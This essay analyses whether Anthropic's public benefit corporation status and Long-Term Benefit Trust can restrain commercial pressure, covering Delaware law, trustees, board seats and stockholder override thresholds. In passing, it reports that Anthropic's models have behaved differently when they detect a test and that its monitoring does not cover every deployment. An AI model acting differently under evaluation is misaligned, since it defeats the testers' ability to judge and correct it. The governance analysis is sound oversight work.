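# Can Anthropic's public benefit status and Long-Term Benefit Trust restrain commercial pressure?

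## What public benefit status requires of Anthropic

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for its Claude models. Its seven founders include Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and his sister Daniela, now president and chair of the board. Dario Amodei left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually left to join Anthropic, according to Contrary Research, a publisher of company profiles. Dario Amodei has said the group believed that models would keep improving as developers put more computing power into them, but that computing power alone would not give the models good values, so someone had to work on safety too. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed part of the company's structure, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the founders also believe safety and commercial success go together,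 because only a company that leads in technology and sales can lead on safety.

That belief is convenient for a company that sells AI, though it may still be true much of the time. The question is whether Anthropic's legal structure can stop it from putting revenue ahead of its mission when the belief is wrong. Commercial pressure here means the pull of investors, customers, suppliers, competitors and employees' shareholdings towards decisions that raise revenue or the share price. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the exchange asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

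In an ordinary company, stockholders elect a board of directors. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, while the chief executive and other managers run the business day to day. Stockholders who dislike the results can vote the directors out, or sell their shares and push the price down. Directors of ordinary companies in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also have a legal duty to stockholders. As two Delaware lawyers, Greco and Guarnera (2026), summarize it in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, directors must seek to maximize the company's long-term value for its stockholders, and may look after workers, customers or the public only as a means to that end.

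Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests alongside a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees without equity in the company, elects a majority of the board.

Anyone who is meant to restrain a company needs information about what it is doing, independence from the people who profit, the legal power to change the outcome, the willingness to use that power, and protection from removal by the people being restrained. Lacking one of these can make the others useless. For example, a trustee who can dismiss directors can't stop the release of a dangerous product if the trustee first learns of it from the newspapers. PBC status alone meets only some of these needs. It protects directors from stockholders' lawsuits and produces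 some information, but it doesn't give anyone new a say in the company's decisions.

### The Delaware statute

Delaware created the PBC form in 2013. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a law firm's briefing, counts nearly two dozen such companies that trade on public markets or plan to. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out the rules in eight short sections of the state's General Corporation Law. Section 362 requires the company to name one or more specific public benefits in its charter, the public document that fixes a company's purpose, classes of stock and voting rights. The law defines a public benefit loosely, as any positive effect on, or reduction in harm to, people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders.

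Anthropic's charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity." The software developer Willison (2026) found in the company's filings that the 2021 version instead promised AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." Both versions make the development of advanced AI part of the public benefit. The purpose clause does not settle whether to hold a model back or release it early, since a board could cite "responsibly" for the first and "develop" for the second.

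The central duty, in section 365(a), requires directors to run the company in a way that balances the financial interests of stockholders, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic accepts this duty in almost the same terms in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public. The statute does not assign weights to these interests or set a minimum level of protection for any of them.

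Section 365(b) sets an easy test for a balancing decision challenged in court. A director has met the duty if the decision was informed, if the director was disinterested (had no personal conflict of interest in it), and if the decision was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Section 365(c) adds that owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict, unless it would create one in an ordinary company. So a director whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price can vote on a product release and still count as disinterested, even though the law is meant to make room for interests other than the share price.

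The Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's trial court for corporate disputes, issued the first written decision applying these words on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) describes the facts. MPower Financing, a student lender and a PBC, was running short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders, which owned about a quarter of the common stock, offered roughly $28 million in new loans on terms that would let them convert their debt into shares and own nearly 85% of the company. A committee of directors hired its own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for better offers and took the deal. Other stockholders sued the committee, alleging that it had failed to search the market properly.

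In an ordinary company, their complaint would have invoked the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1986 case, which requires directors who sell control to get the best price reasonably available. The court held that PBC directors have no such duty, since it would contradict their duty to balance. It left open whether judges might still ask if a PBC board's balancing fell within a range of reasonableness when control changes hands. The plaintiffs lost on the narrower ground that they had attacked only the price and had not alleged facts showing that the directors failed to inform themselves about all the interests in section 365(a). The court treated their late argument that no balancing had taken place as a bare assertion. It equated the "sound judgment" part of the test with the standard for waste, meaning a deal in which the company receives essentially nothing in return.

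Wilson Sonsini advises Anthropic and has an interest in how courts read this statute. Its lawyers welcomed the ruling. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues conclude that informed and disinterested PBC boards with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility." Lawyers at other firms largely agree. Greco and Guarnera call section 365(b) a statutory version of the business judgment rule, the principle that courts do not second-guess honest and informed business decisions. They advise boards to record each of the interests in their minutes. A board that keeps good minutes faces little legal risk under this statute, whichever way it decides.

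The public cannot enforce the balancing requirement. Under section 365(b), the public benefit provisions create no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the effects of the company's conduct. A worker who loses a job to Claude, or the victim of a crime that Claude made easier, may have claims under other laws but cannot sue Anthropic's directors for balancing badly. Only stockholders can, and section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. H2O, an open-access law casebook, notes that ordinary companies have no such minimum. At an illustrative market value of $1 trillion, 2% of Anthropic's shares would cost $20 billion, but because the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough. A charity that cared about the mission could therefore buy enough shares to sue.

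The charity would not gain much there. It would still have to overcome section 365(b), and even if it won, the directors might not have to pay damages. Delaware companies may exempt directors from paying damages for mistakes made in good faith. Under section 365(c), if a director has no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for that purpose unless the charter says otherwise.

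Section 366 requires the company to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must set out the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore judges the company against goals and standards it chose itself. The statute does not require publication or an outside certifier, though a company's charter or bylaws may.

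A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware originally gave stockholders special protections when a company changed its status. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes required and on appraisal rights, which let dissenting stockholders have a court value their shares. The legislature has since replaced that section, and the current subchapter sets no special vote. Under the general rule for charter amendments, the board must propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it, unless the charter requires more. At Anthropic, the founders' company holds 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which is enough for that majority. The board is a stronger obstacle to giving up PBC status, because it must act first and the Trust elects most of its members.

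### A worked example: delaying a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready and expects it to earn $2 billion in its first quarter. Safety staff report that users can get around the model's safeguards against cyberattacks too often, and they ask for three more months. The board sees the sales forecast, the safety report and a note on what competitors are about to release.

If the board votes to wait, the share price falls, and a stockholder sues, the directors almost certainly win. The court asks whether they were informed, and they knew both the cost of waiting and the reason for it. None of them had a side deal. The delay was not waste, because the company got a safer product and a smaller chance of disaster in return.

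Now suppose the board votes to release the model at once with some extra monitoring, and a stockholder who bought shares out of concern for AI safety sues. The directors had read the same safety report. They judged that monitoring would catch most of the abuse, that rivals would soon offer similar abilities anyway, and that the revenue would pay for more safety research. A court applying *Drakes Landing* could rule for the directors even if it found these reasons weak, and a decision that earned the company $2 billion is not waste. These directors would probably win too, but that is uncertain because the only decision so far concerned the rescue of a student lender, and no judge has ruled on a choice of this kind.

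The directors could lose in court if they never opened the safety report, or if one of them had a private stake in a customer waiting for the model. Even then, a stockholder would have to learn of the failure or conflict and plead it in enough detail to survive a motion to dismiss.

The law permits restraint but does not require it. The freedom that PBC status adds is also somewhat limited, because the directors of an ordinary company could delay the model too, by arguing that a catastrophe would ruin the business in the long run. PBC status matters when that argument fails because the harm would fall on outsiders without hurting the company's finances, yet would be bad enough to justify the loss from a delay. An ordinary board would struggle to defend a delay on that ground alone, whereas a PBC board can openly record it as the reason.

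In the Fortune opinion piece *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target. Sections 362 to 367 of Delaware's General Corporation Law do not address this.

### The argument over the form

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, uses Twitter to argue for the PBC form. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report by Ortutay (2026), he asks what Twitter's directors could have done in 2022 if they had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to police the public square. Musk's offer was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company that, Gadinis argues, refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. A PBC board could have weighed the effect on the public square against the price. *Drakes Landing*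 directly supports the legal half of this argument.

But PBC status would have allowed Twitter's board to refuse Musk without requiring it to. The statute also protected the directors of MPower, a PBC, when they handed control of the company to its lenders. The Twitter example fits Anthropic only loosely, because a hostile buyer could not outvote the founders. Commercial pressure is more likely to reach Anthropic through decisions about release dates, safeguards and prices than through a takeover bid, and an ordinary board already has a good deal of freedom in such decisions.

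Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, doubts that public benefit status will hold up under pressure. She told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly." Directors need the legal protection that the status provides at such times, but it helps only if the board wants to hold back. There is also little precedent. The listed PBCs that Ortutay names, among them the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than Anthropic, and none faces a comparable choice between sales and public safety.

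Kreps also points to competition from open-source Chinese models, which will likely answer whatever users ask, and wonders whether American companies will then loosen their own guardrails. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, an article for Fortune, in effect replies that Anthropic has less reason to chase attention with a looser chatbot, because its biggest customers are businesses such as banks, insurers and drugmakers that pay for trust and predictability, and because it has pledged to keep Claude free of advertising. This is a better defense than anything in the statute, but it covers only failures that customers would notice and mind. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that doesn't embarrass it, but much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger design a weapon.

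Benefit to humanity is harder to measure than profit, and experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure its own success. Kreps adds that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" may sincerely believe that whatever they do is good for humanity, and so never ask the right questions. Gadinis answers that a listed company faces many questions from outsiders, and that both securities law and the desire to be trusted push it to respond. But Gadinis also identifies monitoring as Anthropic's weak point. Disclosure rules cannot produce information that the company lacks, and Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code.

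### How Anthropic measures its public benefit

Anthropic does more than section 366 demands. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is open to everyone, and Daniela Amodei's foreword promises a new one every year. It assesses the company against five "pillars", each of which describes a state of the world. Anthropic defines them on its website:

| Pillar | What success would mean |
|---|---|
| The technical problems of AI safety are solved | Developers can build and deploy powerful AI without severe, irreversible harm |
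| AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law | Developers everywhere follow safe practices, under industry norms and regulation |
| AI strengthens democracy and global stability | Democracies lead in AI and use it to serve the public and promote peace |
| AI expands prosperity and human flourishing | AI brings unprecedented growth, and everyone gains the means to live well |
| AI's benefits are shared by everyone | The benefits and opportunities reach people everywhere |

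These are outcomes for the whole world, and according to the foreword, Anthropic directly controls only some of them. They can also conflict. In the example of the delayed model, the technical safety pillar is a reason to wait, while the pillars on democratic leadership and prosperity could each support an early release. The definitions contain no rule for choosing between them, so a board could cite the framework, like the charter, to justify either vote.

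The foreword's opening examples have a similar slant. Claude designed protein binders, small proteins that latch onto a target, as many medicines do. It cut the time the World Health Organization's Africa office needs for an Ebola situation report from as much as a day to under an hour. It helped defenders find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software. If the figures are right, these are real benefits, but they come from people using Anthropic's product and grow as sales grow, so they are little evidence of what the company would give up.

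The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund does involve giving something up. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced it on October 18, eight days before the company filed to go public. If stockholders approve, the Fund would receive 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a set baseline. The money might go to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers displaced by AI, and Anthropic has ruled out spending the Fund's shares on lobbying or political donations. Anthropic told the Associated Press that the Fund, the founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth, and a program that matches employees' donations would together direct roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

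The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity for flexibility, and later additions to the Fund are at the board's discretion. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the Fund or who would receive its money. Even with independent managers, the Fund would not be a check on Anthropic, because it distributes the company's gains after the company has made them. Its assets are Anthropic stock, so a decision that raises the share price also raises the Fund's value, regardless of how it affects the people the Fund is meant to help.

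## The Trust's power to choose directors

A public benefit board may hold back a profitable product, but only if its members want to, so it matters that the Trust picks most of Anthropic's directors. The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which the company wrote into the papers for an early funding round in 2021. The committee was due to elect its first director in 2023, and Anthropic says it used the intervening time to test the legal design for weaknesses and look for suitable people. The present Trust replaced the committee at the close of the Series C, a later funding round, and Anthropic announced it in September 2023.

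### How the Trust works

Anthropic's Trust is a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware allows. Most trusts have named beneficiaries, who can take the trustees to court if they neglect the property in their care. Anthropic's Trust has a purpose instead, which mirrors the company's own. Its trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic combine profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement, the contract that governs the Trust, lets the company enforce this duty, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. They mention no such right for members of the public.

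The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. Anthropic's filing for the listing provides for five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Class T stock has no economic rights and no vote on general stockholder matters, according to Anthropic's registration statement. Its holder elects and removes the Class T directors, who fill a majority of board seats. The class now consists of one share. The Trust owned a thousand until a charter amendment merged them in September 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post that drew on the charter in force before the listing.

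The Trust's power to elect directors grew in stages. Under the first plan, it would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority within four years whatever happened. It said it did not hand over the majority at once because the structure was an experiment that might need correcting, and because a young company often works best when it has few people to consult. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the Trust fills four of them.

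Trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and sitting trustees elect their successors. They must first consult the directors and the chief executive, but management has no vote. Anthropic says trustees hold no equity, take no share of the profits and are paid only for their time and service. A trustee who favors delaying a model therefore loses no money if the share price falls, unlike the founders or any employee who owns stock.

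Class T stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. In the charter that loops read, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Anthropic does not need the trustees' consent for either, but the notice gives them time to object, press the board, or replace directors before the deal closes. Neither example is an ordinary product launch, so the trustees may have no right to notice before one.

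In October 2026, when loops wrote, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The Trust appears to be a party to the voting agreement, which could in principle oblige it to appoint directors in a particular way. loops thought both agreements might be published with the listing documents, but argued that a company with Anthropic's stated purpose should have published them already.

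### What the trustees can and cannot do

The trustees choose and dismiss Anthropic's directors, and they advise the board and management, especially on the risks and social effects of AI. They can't directly stop a decision, because they do not vote at board meetings, set budgets or approve models. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected the board to make the decisions of consequence, and that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. News reports often describe the Trust in strong terms. The headline of *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) calls it the trust that "controls" Anthropic's board, and Anthropic itself speaks of a check on how it develops and deploys AI. These descriptions are accurate about who sits on the board, but a reader could easily take them to mean that the trustees can stop a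 decision.

Suppose the board has voted to immediately release the model discussed earlier, which could earn $2 billion in its first quarter. Trustees who think this reckless can first try to persuade the directors to change their minds. If that fails, they can remove the Class T directors who voted for release, but must then find willing replacements. The new directors have to read the safety report and the sales forecast, because a hasty vote would lose the legal protection given to an informed one. They then have to outvote the rest of the board, and if the chief executive resists, they may have to find a new one. These steps would take weeks or longer, while Anthropic can launch a model in a day.

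So the trustees have little chance of stopping a release they learn of late, but they have more influence over the next one. A director who expects hard questions from the trustees and wants to keep the seat has a reason to ask management those questions first. Anthropic gives a similar example of the Trust at work, in which the trustees can make sure the company's leaders have an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

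The Trust exerts this influence through the board, but it is unclear whether a risky release has to go before it. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, a report for Tech Policy Press (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the University of Texas law scholar Kevin Frazier says he has not seen any explicit mandate in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on such a question. At OpenAI, a safety committee of the nonprofit parent can halt a model's release under a memorandum with California's attorney general, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's published descriptions of the Trust contain nothing comparable. However, OpenAI's committee may never use this power, and several of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business.

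### Who the trustees and directors have been

The first five trustees were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the group; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a global health charity; Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and founder of the Alignment Research Center; and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, a charity.

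By July 2026 Shah was the only original trustee left. Anthropic had by then announced the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and previously worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, followed on January 21, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July. Cuéllar left in August, and on October 21 Anthropic announced the appointment of Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The Trust then had four trustees, with Shah still as chair, and one empty seat.

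The Trust's first known choices for the board were Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House, joined later. Anthropic did not say who had appointed him, but loops worked out by elimination that the Trust must have. Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, joined next, and Anthropic announced that his arrival gave Trust appointees a majority of the board. The announcement lists Kreps, who resigned in May 2026, as a fellow director, so the Trust's appointees reached a majority no later than that month. Anthropic therefore kept its promise of a majority within four years.

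The board looked like this in October 2026:

| Who elects the director | Director | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The Trust | Reed Hastings | Lead independent director |
| The Trust | Chris Liddell | Member of the safety and risk committee |
| The Trust | Vas Narasimhan | Member of the safety and risk committee |
| The Trust | Empty since May, as of October 7 | |
| Stockholders | Dario Amodei | Chief executive |
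| Stockholders | Daniela Amodei | President and chair of the board |
| Stockholders | Yasmin Razavi | Elected by preferred stockholders before the listing |

Because the Trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and is exempt from some of the usual requirements, including an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, found that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Investors usually rely on such a committee to keep executives from shaping the board that supervises them. The Trust still elects the Class T directors, but, oddly, the power of this independent body is also the legal basis for putting an executive on the nominating committee.

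### The empty seat and the tie-breaking vote

With all seven seats full, the four Class T directors can outvote the other three. After Kreps left, the Trust had three directors on a board of six. If the board had split along those lines, the vote would have been three to three. Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter.

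How much the tie-breaking rule matters depends on what the board is voting on. Suppose management needs the board's approval to release the $2 billion model, and the three Class T directors vote no while the Amodeis and Razavi vote yes. A tie would normally block the release, but under the rule Dario Amodei's second vote approves it. Now suppose management can release the model without approval, and the Class T directors propose a delay. Their motion gets only three of the four votes it needs, so it fails with or without the rule. A motion to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive would fail on the same tie, even though he would presumably have a conflict of interest and could not break it.

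With the seat empty, the Trust therefore could not force a decision through, and because of the tie-breaking rule it could not block one either. No such split is known to have happened. A single absence or recusal among the Class T directors could also produce a tie on a full board, so a majority of one is fragile even when the Trust has filled all its seats.

The seat was still empty on October 7. A Reuters report that KSL carried on October 27, after the company had filed for its listing, mentions Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan but no fourth Class T director. In November Stokel-Walker wrote that the Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, but not how many it has appointed. It is just as uncertain whether the tie-breaking rule still applies. The rule was in the pre-listing charter, which loops expected Anthropic to amend again immediately before the shares began trading.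 If that amendment removed the rule, the Class T directors could at least block a proposal with three votes out of six.

### Objections to the people and the process

The trustees could have prevented this problem, because filling the board seat was their job. They left it empty for more than four months while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Trust itself had only three of its five trustees between Cuéllar's departure and Stubbs's arrival. The first search for trustees took a year, and a careful search makes conflicts of interest less likely. loops presumes that Kreps resigned because of such a conflict. The need for care is a fair excuse for an empty seat on the Trust, where four people can do most of what five can, but a poor one for the board seat, because that vacancy left the Trust without its majority. The trustees can also remove a director who disappoints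 them, so they had less reason to wait for the ideal candidate.

Critics also object that the trustees look for directors among successful executives, who have spent their careers making companies grow. Narasimhan's defenders can reasonably reply that he is used to waiting for test results before selling anything, since, as Daniela Amodei noted, he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most heavily regulated industries. But a drugmaker waits because a regulator can refuse to approve the drug, while Anthropic's directors would have to hold back a product themselves, against the wishes of the managers they work with. Anthropic's assurance that trustees have no financial stake in the company also does not cover the directors they elect.

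The shortage of technical expertise is more serious. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the registration statement by a writer on AI, concludes that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." Anthropic's own descriptions of the trustees support this. Anthropic says in the registration statement that it intends them to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. But when Bernanke joined in July, it summed up the four trustees' experience as global health, national security, law, policy and economics, with no mention of AI safety. Stubbs, who joined in October, uses AI tools every day in research and has written about how hard it is to reproduce results when models give different answers to the same question. That knowledge is useful, but it is quite different from knowing how a model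 might deceive its testers. Christiano, who did have that expertise, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026.

When safety staff and sales staff disagree about a technical finding, neither the trustees nor the directors they have chosen can easily tell who is right. They have to rely on Anthropic's own researchers or ask for outside help. The trustees pick directors and do not test models, and a person can judge character without being able to read an evaluation of a model's hacking skills. Bernanke also knows a great deal about how institutions fail under stress. These strengths would be enough if the directors had the technical expertise the trustees lack, but the two members of the board's safety and risk committee are a pharmaceutical executive and a former White House official.

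Frazier calls the whole design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and part of the gamble is on their independence. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, reported on August 4 that Cuéllar had left the Trust after less than seven months to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he had been lenient with the company as a trustee. But a trustee who can hope for a senior post at Anthropic has something to gain from its goodwill, and the ban on holding equity doesn't remove that incentive. Stubbs's link to the company is weaker. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had helped Harvard's largest faculty secure access to leading AI models, including Claude. He was acting for a customer, and it would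 be hard to find a scientist of his standing who had no dealings with any AI company.

A subtler difficulty is that Anthropic uses its trustees as advisers. For instance, it said that Bernanke would advise on its economic research. Working with the staff is a good way for a trustee to learn what goes on inside the company, but it also makes the trustee a contributor to work that the Trust may later have to criticize.

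Trustees rely on Anthropic for most of what they know. Their agreement with the company lets them request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse, for example, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid expense that clearly exceeds the benefit. These exceptions look reasonable, and trustees could presumably use their right to resources to hire independent experts. Knowing what to ask for is harder. Trustees with other full-time jobs, such as Shah and Fontaine, will mostly see what management thinks is worth showing them. Trustees would depend less on management if they had their own staff and regularly talked to employees without managers in the room.

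The trustees have said little in public about disagreements. When Narasimhan joined, Shah described the Trust's role as appointing directors who will make sure that Anthropic responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders and its mission. Bernanke promised to contribute in any way he could, and Stubbs said he was joining as a grandfather who wanted AI to serve humanity in the long term. There is no reason to doubt these remarks, but Anthropic published or supplied them to welcome new colleagues, and they don't mention any advice that management rejected or any director the trustees considered removing.

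Finally, Class T directors have the same balancing duty as the rest of the board, so they cannot lawfully ignore the stockholders just because the Trust elected them. The trustees have to respect a similar balance. The directors' duty limits the Trust less than it seems to, because it allows a board to vote either way on most hard questions. A director's own priorities therefore usually decide their vote, and the Trust can choose directors for their priorities. It can also remove a director whose judgment it no longer trusts, without having to prove in court that the director broke the law.

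## Who can override the Trust

The trustees can remove a director without going to court, but a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change or end the Trust without the trustees' consent. This override has been part of the design from the start. In 2023 Morley and colleagues, who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, listed three ways to make a major change to the Trust: the trustees and stockholders can agree on it, the trustees and directors could agree on it until the Trust gained the power to elect most of the board, or a supermajority of stockholders can impose it.

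Morley and colleagues call the supermajority's power a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees. They write that the required majority grows over time because the company will have more experience with the Trust and a greater need for commitment as its technology becomes more powerful. They do not say how large the majority must be or who owns enough stock to form one.

### The argument that the Trust is powerless

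In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes a newsletter on AI companies, argued that the trustees might have no real power. The argument, in AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Stockholders can overrule, change or abolish the Trust without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic and its lawyers both acknowledge.
2. Anthropic had not published the required majorities, so outsiders could not tell how hard an override would be.
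3. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might own enough stock to reach the threshold together.
4. Groups of stockholders can also "enforce" the Trust, and the trust agreement, which nobody outside could read, might contain other weaknesses.
5. Stockholders may never need to use these powers, because the threat alone could stop trustees from acting against their interests.

Stein-Perlman concluded that the public information was consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers as soon as it did something stockholders disliked. Anthropic's silence also seemed a bad sign, since a company with strong terms would have little reason to hide them. Stein-Perlman objected to the secrecy but did not want the trustees to be all-powerful, and accepted that someone might have to step in if the Trust collapsed or acted illegitimately.

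The suspicion about Amazon and Google is now less convincing because, according to Lichtenberg, both hold a class of stock that generally has no vote. The right to enforce the Trust is also probably less worrying than it sounds, because a trust without beneficiaries needs someone else who can sue a careless trustee. The point about threats is harder to answer because it does not depend on who owns the stock or on the exact threshold.

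### What the charter showed

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the State of Delaware and published the missing thresholds in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could change the Trust's rights under the charter by winning either a single count of all the general votes or three separate counts. Both methods became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust was due to gain its board majority.

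| Votes counted | Needed until November 2025 | Needed since November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Single count:** all stock with general votes | 75% | 85% |
| **Separate counts:** founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
| and Series A preferred stock | A majority | 50% |
| and all other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |

Venture investors usually buy preferred stock. The single count left out Class T stock and nonvoting preferred stock. Its base was all outstanding votes, so not voting had the same effect as voting no.

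Changing the Trust's rights under the charter also required approval from 75% of the board. On a full board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the four Class T directors. These terms are stronger than was feared in the original argument. Stein-Perlman found them only mildly reassuring, because it was still unclear who owned the voting stock and what the trust agreement contained.

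Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said in 2023 that the required majorities would rise as the Trust's power phased in, but the charter's threshold rose only after the last phase ended. Stein-Perlman found this odd and suggested that Anthropic might have been describing the trust agreement rather than the charter.

### The charter and the trust agreement

loops found nothing in the October 2026 charter that would let other stockholders override the Trust, and inferred that any power to end it is probably in the trust agreement. The charter does have a procedure for converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock, which would take away the Trust's power to elect directors, but it requires the Trust's own consent as well as large majorities of several other classes.

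A change to the trust agreement could get around the charter's protections without violating the charter. If the agreement allows a supermajority of stockholders to replace the trustees, the new trustees would hold the same Class T share. They could use it to remove the Class T directors, or consent to its conversion.

The trust agreement may use the same 75% and 85% thresholds as the charter, because Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the two share a single set of amendment procedures. But the listing has since changed the classes of stock that those percentages counted. In May 2026, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter noted in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the full details of the override were still not public.

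Anthropic had not made the trust agreement or the voting agreement public by early October, and it is unclear whether it released them with its final prospectus, which Financer's *Anthropic IPO* dates to November 18. The most important terms are therefore unconfirmed: what percentage an override now needs, which classes of stock count towards it, and whether the board or anyone else must also approve.

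### Who votes since the listing

Anthropic now has five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders, among others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |
| F | The founders' company, which holds the single share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
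| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and the Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which holds the single share | Elects and removes the Class T directors | No |

Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that the founders and the trustees together choose every director, because the founders use their Class F stock to fill the three board seats that the Trust does not control. Issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%.

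The seven founders decide by majority how to vote the Class F share. If there is no majority, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other stockholders in effect decide. The share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the full 50.1% of votes on general matters, so if only three were left, two of them could outvote every other stockholder.

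Once Class F disappears, Class A stockholders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and the Trust will still elect the other four. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust will run Anthropic from then on. That fairly describes the board, but only if nobody has used the override by then.

### Who could carry an override

If an override still requires 85% of the general vote, the outcome depends heavily on whether Class F counts. The 2024 charter excluded Class T from that vote but did not mention Class F, which did not exist yet.

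If Class F counts toward the 85% needed for an override, the founders would start with 50.1% of the vote and need another 34.9 points. Class A has the other 49.9%, so they would need support from the holders of about 70% of it. The founders could block any override by voting no, and so could other stockholders who own slightly more than 30% of Class A.

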